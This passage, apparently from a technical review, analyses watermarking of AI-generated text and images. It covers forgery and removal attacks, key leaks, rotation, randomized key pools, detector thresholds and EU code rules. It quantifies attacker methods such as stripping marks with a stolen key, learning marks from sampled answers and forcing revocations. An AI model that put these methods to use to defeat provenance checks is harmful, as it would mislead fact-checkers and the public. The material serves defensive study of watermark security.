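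This method is difficult to scale. In Wang and colleagues' calibration tests, 1.4 percent of unrelated pictures matched a given description closely enough to pass. That rate is tolerable when the detector compares a picture with a single description, but a search of ten billion stored pictures would produce about 140 million false matches. The provider would need either a much stricter comparison, which edits would break more often, or a serial number in the mark that points to one record.

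The main benefit of a stored copy is that a person can look at it. If the heating company kept the full text of its notice, it could put the two versions side by side and show that "off" had become "on", which a detector can't do at any threshold. A fingerprint alone may be too coarse to reveal the change, but keeping the full text means storing every customer's conversation, which many customers would object to. Deleting the record after a month would reduce the privacy risk but leave the company unable to answer a forgery that appeared later. Stored copies don't help against removal unless somebody also searches for unmarked content.

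### What would settle the question

| | Proved | Known only from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by random walk | It succeeds if the attacker can judge quality and small changes can lead to any good answer | How long it takes and how good the result is |
| Signatures hidden in content | Nobody without the private key can sign new content | How much editing the hidden signature survives |
| Pseudorandom codes | Marked pictures look like unmarked ones, given large enough parameters | How often the mark survives compression and regeneration |
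| Tripwire-WM | The added description doesn't make the mark easier to spot | How often forgeries pass |

These proofs don't contradict each other. A provider could use both a signature that nobody can forge and a robust mark that survives ordinary use, as long as it reports the two results separately and accepts that a capable attacker can remove both. Nobody has shown that a single yes-or-no check can pass content after harmless edits and reject it after harmful ones. Such a check would have to detect when an edit changes the meaning.

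An experiment could measure how close a text watermark comes to resisting both attacks. Researchers would take 1,000 marked answers and prepare two new versions of each, one reworded without changing the meaning and one with a single important fact reversed. People would check both versions. The researchers would then compare how often the mark survives in the reworded versions and in the false ones. The green-list mark that Pang and colleagues tested survived in 94 percent of false versions. If a scheme kept the mark in 90 percent of the reworded versions and in fewer than 1 percent of the false ones, designers would no longer have to choose between resisting removal and resisting forgery.

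For images, the equivalent pair would be a compressed copy of a picture and a version with a different person in the same scene. The attackers should know the watermark's design and have the provider's image model, because both assumptions changed the results above. They should also be able to query the detector as often as the public could. If the watermark survived most of the compression but the detector still accepted it after the person was changed, the designer would still have to choose between resisting removal and resisting forgery for the pictures most likely to cause a scandal.

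## What happens when a key is exposed, and whether rotation helps

The designs compared so far depend on the attacker not having the key. A provider can prepare for a key being exposed by replacing it at intervals, which is called key rotation. A new key protects the content that the provider marks from then on. It does much less for older content, because the detector must still recognise marks made with the old key, and anyone who has that key can put the old mark on something new.

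### Five routes to exposure

What an outsider gains depends on how they get the key, or learn enough to imitate it, and on whether the detector uses the same key or a public one.

| Route | With a shared key | With public-key checking |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody leaks or steals the secret | Helps both attacks | Helps forgery |
| An attacker learns from many samples | Helps both attacks | Doesn't reveal the private key |
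| An attacker queries the detector without limit | Helps both attacks | Helps removal, but anyone can already run the check |
| The provider releases the detector or its weights | Helps both attacks | Helps removal |
| The provider shares the key with partners | Helps both attacks if a partner leaks or misuses it | Helps forgery if a partner holds the private key |

A stolen shared key can greatly reduce the number of edits a remover needs. The heating company's safety notice has 160 green tokens out of 200. Without the key, a remover would have to replace more than 50 words to bring the notice's expected score below the threshold. With the key, the remover can pick words whose replacement turns two tokens red at once, so as few as 16 replacements could be enough. Under public-key checking, stealing the private key barely helps a remover, who can already use the public key to check whether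 each edit has worked.

Releasing one watermarking model can also weaken another. Gowal and colleagues warn that if a company publishes one model and keeps a similar one private, outsiders can develop attacks on the published model and then try them on the private one.

Partners add places where a key can leak. According to Anthropic, supported Claude models carry the text watermark when customers reach them through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry. If the marking software for any of these services runs on another company's servers, the key is only as safe as those servers. A provider could give each partner a separate key, which would show whose key had leaked, but the detector would then have to check more keys.

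### What rotation gains

Rotation limits how many samples an attacker can collect for any one key. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* measured how that number affects forgery of SelfHash, a green-list variant. The forger had access to the provider's model and tried to produce harmful text that the detector would accept. The forger succeeded in 9 percent of attempts after collecting 10 or 100 answers, and in 79 percent after collecting 10,000. Most of the increase came above 500 answers.

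If the provider retired a key before anyone had collected 500 answers, this forger would therefore have little data to learn from. But the provider has to guess how many answers are safe to release based on the best attack it knows, and a better attack may work with samples that are already public.

Quarterly rotation comes nowhere near that limit. An attacker could gather the 30,000 answers that Jovanović and colleagues used in 2024 by collecting only about 330 a day for three months. If the provider changed the key every hour, the attacker would have to collect more than eight answers a second, which is much easier to notice, but the provider would create 8,760 keys a year.

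Rotation also reduces the number of items that lose their mark when a provider has to revoke a key. Suppose a provider marks 100 million items each quarter, or a billion in two and a half years. If it uses one key throughout and has to revoke it after a leak, all billion items lose their mark, compared with 100 million if it changes the key each quarter.

However, the keys must not leak together. A detector for shared-key marks needs every key it is meant to recognise, so a break-in at the detection server could expose all ten.

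None of this hinders somebody who removes a mark by having another model reword the text, since that takes no key.

### A first-quarter key that leaks in August

Suppose the provider used one key from January to March and another from April, and somebody publishes the old key in August. The provider's current marks are safe, but the detector still tests for the old key because people are still sharing content from February. If a forger writes a vile text in August, marks it with the old key and says it dates from February, the detector will find a valid mark.

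A careless forger may include details that reveal the date. If the text mentions something that happened in July, the provider's model can't have written it in the first quarter. But a racist rant, or a picture of a politician in an ordinary room, may contain no such clue.

The provider could revoke the key so that the detector stops accepting it. This stops the forger, but the detector also stops recognizing the mark on every genuine item from January to March, just as if the marks had been stripped. An attacker who wanted to strip the marks from a lot of AI content at once could steal an old key, publish it and wait for the provider to revoke it.

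Rotation limits how much genuine content becomes unverifiable when the provider retires an exposed key, but a forger who has that key can forge any number of new items for as long as the detector accepts it.

A public-key mark could avoid much of this. Checking needs only the public key, so the provider could destroy each private key at the end of its quarter. A thief who broke in during August could not then steal the key for first-quarter content. The provider could not destroy a shared key this way, because the detector still needs it. Rotation therefore limits forgery far more under public-key checking. However, a thief who copied the first-quarter private key before 31 March could keep using it, and a signature hidden in the content tolerates little editing.

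### Proving when an item was made

If the provider can tell when an item was made, it can judge first-quarter marks individually instead of accepting or rejecting them all. Every genuine item marked with that key existed by 31 March, so the detector could keep accepting the mark on items with independent proof that they existed by then and treat it as doubtful on everything else. A date inside the watermark wouldn't count as proof, because anyone with the key can write any date.

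The provider could choose a later cut-off and accept anything that existed before it learned of the leak in August. This would keep more genuine content, such as a picture made in March and first posted in May. But if the thief took the key in April and published it only in August, any forgeries posted in between would pass too. A cut-off of 31 March would exclude those forgeries, but also the genuine picture posted in May.

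Signed metadata can supply the date. In the EU's code, Bontcheva and colleagues ask providers to include a time-stamp where the system knows the time. Screenshots and pasted text won't carry this time-stamp, and it proves nothing if the thief has both the watermark key and the signing key, so the provider should store the two keys separately.

Another rule in the Code, which requires that anyone who checks a piece of content can download the result in a digitally signed form with a hash of the content and a time-stamp, could incidentally help. A fact-checker who tested a picture before the key leaked and kept the result could later prove that this exact file already carried the mark. But the result wouldn't cover a recompressed copy, which would have a different hash, and nobody will have checked most items.

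A log or fingerprint store could cover everything the provider made, and a forgery made with the first-quarter key would normally match nothing in it. But Gowal and colleagues expect companies to delete fingerprints after a set time. The Code also limits retention and gives users control over what the provider logs, so the first-quarter records may be gone by August.

### Checking forty keys

A provider that changes its key every quarter for ten years has 40 keys to check, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags 0.1 percent of unmarked texts and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a given text is

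1 − (1 − 0.001)^40 ≈ 3.9%

To keep the total at 0.1 percent, each of the 40 tests can flag only about 0.0025 percent. That rate is low enough even if the tests aren't independent, because the total can't exceed the sum of the separate rates.

In the green-list test, the stricter false-positive rate raises the threshold from about 3.1 standard deviations to about 4.1, which in a 200-token text means from 122 green tokens to 129. A passage with 160 green tokens clears both thresholds. But if someone edits a passage until each token has a 62.5 percent chance of being green, it would pass the lower threshold about 70 percent of the time and the higher one only about 30 percent. Keeping old keys therefore makes light editing a more effective removal attack.

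The threshold rises slowly after that. With the 8,760 keys from a year of hourly rotation, it would be about 5.2 standard deviations, or 137 green tokens. Most freshly marked text would still exceed the threshold, but the detector would have to run thousands of tests on every passage.

Extra versions require more computation for images, because each check may involve running a neural network. Gowal and colleagues expect companies to run detection far more often than marking, for example on most of what people share online. They set the threshold from held-out unmarked images, and with n images their method can't certify a false positive rate below 1 in n + 1. Certifying a rate of 0.0025 percent would take about 40,000 unmarked images for each version. Google can easily find that many, but a small company might struggle to collect a varied enough set.

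A label naming the quarter would let the detector test a single key. The Code already requires providers to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, and one option is a signpost in the content that anyone can read, showing which detector to use. A provider could add the quarter to its signpost. But an attacker could remove or change the signpost, so the detector would have to test all 40 keys whenever the signpost was missing or the key for the quarter it named didn't match.

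### Drawing a key at random

A provider can also use several keys at the same time. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* proposes that the provider draw a key at random for each query from a small pool, usually four in the tests. The detector checks for every key in the pool. It accepts the content as the provider's if it finds exactly one, and treats it as a forgery if it finds two or more.

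The rule relies on the fact that a forger who trains on thousands of answers without knowing which key marked each one will learn a blend of all four keys. Text written from that blend tends to score high under several keys at once, which a genuine answer rarely does.

The researchers prove a limit on how often such a forger can succeed. Let r be the number of keys and p the chance that a forgery triggers any particular one. If p is the same for every key and the keys' results are independent, the chance of triggering exactly one is

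r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r − 1)

With four keys, a strong imitation with a p of 0.9 passes only 0.4 percent of the time, because it nearly always triggers several of them. A weaker one with a p of 0.25 passes 42 percent of the time, the highest rate for any p. An attacker can't raise this limit by collecting more samples while the assumptions hold.

A limit of 42 percent is still high when a forger needs only one success. Adding keys barely lowers it, to 39 percent with eight keys and never below about 37 percent.

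In the tests, forgers who couldn't sort the samples succeeded less often than the limit allows. On four green-list variants, a forger who estimated the watermark from 10,000 answers got harmful text past a single-key detector in 64 to 87 percent of attempts. With four keys, the range was 15 to 26 percent. For a forger who trained a model on the answers, the success rate fell from 82 to 6 percent on one set of harmful requests and from 74 to 1 percent on another. In a small image study of averaging attacks on Tree-Ring watermarks, it fell from 100 to 2 percent. The detector was designed for an overall false positive rate of 1 percent, and it rejected about 3 percent of genuine texts.

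Splitting the samples among several keys accounts for part of the drop in forgery. The researchers also tested a looser rule that accepted a text if the detector found any of the four keys, much as a detector does after ordinary rotation. In one test, the forgery rate fell from 75 percent with a single key to 51 percent under the looser rule and 21 percent under the rule requiring exactly one key.

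The exactly-one rule also makes some failed forgeries visible, which Wang and colleagues wanted from their image watermark. A text that triggers two keys suggests that somebody is imitating the provider, but innocent users can cause the same result. If a student joins two 500-token answers into an essay, there is a 75 percent chance that the answers have different keys. If they do, and each answer is 80 percent green under its own key, with green and red lists of equal size, the essay scores about 9.5 under both keys. The researchers therefore recommend labelling such results as needing review. A provider that followed this advice would have to review many long documents, because people often assemble them from several answers.

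A stricter threshold can make a detector accept a forgery it would otherwise reject. In a test with two keys, one of the study's forged texts scored 4.93 under the first key and 3.59 under the second. At an overall false positive rate of 1 in 100, the threshold is about 2.6, so the detector finds both keys and rejects the text. At 1 in a million, the threshold is about 4.89, so the detector finds only the first key and accepts the text. To prevent this, a provider could use the strict threshold to accept a mark and a lower one to look for signs of a second mark.

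### Sorting the samples by key

The limit doesn't apply if forgers can work out which samples share a key. The researchers gave one attacker answers labelled by key, and the attacker used them to train a program to sort the rest. With 5,000 labelled answers per key, the program was 92 percent accurate. The attacker then learned from the largest sorted group and got harmful text accepted 65 percent of the time.

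With ordinary rotation, the date of each answer shows which key the provider was using, information that a provider with a random pool would never give out. A forger facing quarterly keys can learn from one quarter's answers at a time, so the looser rule's 51 percent makes rotation look more effective than it is.

Another attacker had no labels and grouped the answers by their word patterns. With 5,000 answers per key, or 20,000 in all, it succeeded 62 percent of the time against Unigram, a scheme with one fixed green list per key, and 45 percent against SelfHash, both above the 42 percent limit. Unigram answers are easy to group because each key favours the same words in every answer. With the same number of answers, an attacker who didn't know the scheme succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against SelfHash, but under Kerckhoffs's principle, defenders should assume that attackers do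 know it.

Having very few samples can also help a forger. In the image study, forgeries made by averaging five pictures passed the four-key detector 45 percent of the time, probably because one key can dominate such a small set. These forgeries were poor in quality, at about 17 decibels. Forgeries made from 50 or more pictures looked better but triggered several keys.

A forger who copies a single genuine item avoids the problem of mixed keys. Changing "off" to "on" in the boiler notice leaves exactly one key's mark, and transferring the starting noise from one marked picture to another should do the same. The study does not cover attacks that alter genuine answers. Having four keys doesn't make theft harder either, since a thief who has one of them can mark a text with it and pass the check. Revoking that key then leaves about a quarter of the provider's genuine content without a valid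 mark.

*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* states in its October 2026 revision that rotating keys may still be necessary if a key leaks or attackers learn to sort the samples by key. The study's own sorting attacks show that this is a realistic worry. The earlier abstract, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, called the defence "provably forgery-resistant" however much marked content an attacker collects, provided that attackers can't easily tell the keys apart. That would give a provider little reason to rotate its keys. The revision drops the phrase and states that the limit on forgery depends on independent results.

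### Encoders that nobody can recall

Replacing the secret is harder when it is built into trained networks, as with Google's image watermark. Gowal and colleagues treat each encoder as a version that Google must keep detecting, because images marked with it are already in circulation. Google can update the decoder whenever it learns of a new attack, but it can't make the marks on old images more varied or harder to copy, so protection against copying has to be built into the encoder before release.

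They expect several versions to be in use eventually. Detecting them all takes more computing and makes it harder to decide what counts as marked, and a new version may inherit weaknesses from an old one. A forger who can imitate an old version is in the same position as one who has the first-quarter key. If Google abandoned a version that covered even 5 percent of its first ten billion marked images and video frames, 500 million of them would effectively become unmarked.

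Rotation can also expose the pattern it is meant to protect. If a user generates the same picture before and after the encoder changes, subtracting one copy from the other cancels the picture and leaves the difference between the two marks. To prevent this comparison, Gowal and colleagues recommend that the same model, prompt and random seed always produce exactly the same marked picture. Using a random key for every query would break that rule on any service that lets users repeat a picture. The provider could fix this by choosing the key from the prompt and seed with a secret function, so that a repeated request always gets the same key.

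### What the European code allows

Bontcheva and colleagues let providers offer their detector as a public specification, as software or as an online service. For a shared-key mark, only the online service keeps the key secret. If the public may see the content, they must also be able to use the detector. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must have free access with no limit on requests.

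This comes close to the unlimited queries in the table of routes. The Code encourages rate limits as a defence against attacks, but providers can't apply them to groups with a right to unlimited use. An attacker who took over a university's account could query the detector as often as the university could. The Code also requires providers to protect access where uncontrolled use could compromise the mark, so they can at least verify who is querying the detector.

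Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended monitoring submissions for repeated small variations, but privacy rules make this harder. The Code requires the provider to delete each submission immediately after checking it and allows it to keep only minimal data, such as traffic logs, for security. The provider could see that an account had made 10,000 requests, but could not easily tell that they were all versions of one paragraph.

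A provider may retire a detector only if the replacement works at least as well and still recognises content the provider marked earlier. That rule is hard to reconcile with revoking a stolen key. A provider that revoked its first-quarter key would have to explain to a regulator why three months of its output no longer tested as marked, although the rule covers replacing a detector and lawyers could argue about how it applies after a theft. A company that closes without a replacement must give its detector to the authorities in confidence. If marking and detection share a key, the authorities would then have what they need to forge the mark.

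The Code makes an exception for plain text, letting providers restrict text detectors to verified experts until more reliable methods become standard. The stated reason is that weak results could mislead people, but the restriction also reduces the number of people who can probe the detector.

Anthropic has taken this route. Its text detector is in private preview, open to the kinds of organisation the Code lists and to selected companies that need to check marks on their own Claude output. Its tool for checking signed metadata on files is free for anyone to use, which is safe because verifying a signature needs only a public key.

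Every customer can collect Claude's answers and learn about the watermark from them, even if access to the detector is restricted. Anthropic also plans to widen that access. If it found an attack, it could close the detector again, but the attackers would keep whatever they had already learned. Only a new key would make that knowledge useless against new text.

### A trial with a planted leak

Researchers could leak a key on purpose to test whether changing keys limits what a forger can do. Using the published SynthID-Text code, which the random-key study didn't test, they would mark a year's worth of answers in three ways: with one key throughout, with a new key each quarter, and with keys picked at random from a pool of four. Teams that knew the scheme would get 100,000 dated answers from each arrangement, without key labels, and try to forge the mark. The researchers would then give every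 team one of the keys and let them try again.

The first round would show how much each arrangement hinders learning from samples. For the random pool, the researchers should also count how many keys each forgery triggers. If p is 0.25 and the results are independent, about 32 percent of forgeries should trigger no key, 42 percent exactly one, 21 percent two and 5 percent more than two. If far more than 42 percent triggered exactly one, the forgers would have learned to sort the samples, and the proved limit would not protect against them.

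In the second round, forgery should succeed almost every time until the provider revokes the key, so the researchers would measure how many genuine marks are lost through revocation. They could take 1,000 genuine marked items of the kind that fact-checkers examine and look for proof of when each one existed, such as signed metadata, archived web pages or saved detection results. If they could date 950 of them to before the key was retired, a provider could revoke a leaked key and lose only 5 percent of its genuine marks. If they could date only 200, it would lose 80 percent, and many providers would probably keep using the key and accept the forgeries. Items that nobody has examined are likely to be harder to date, so the researchers should repeat the count on a random sample of ordinary posts.
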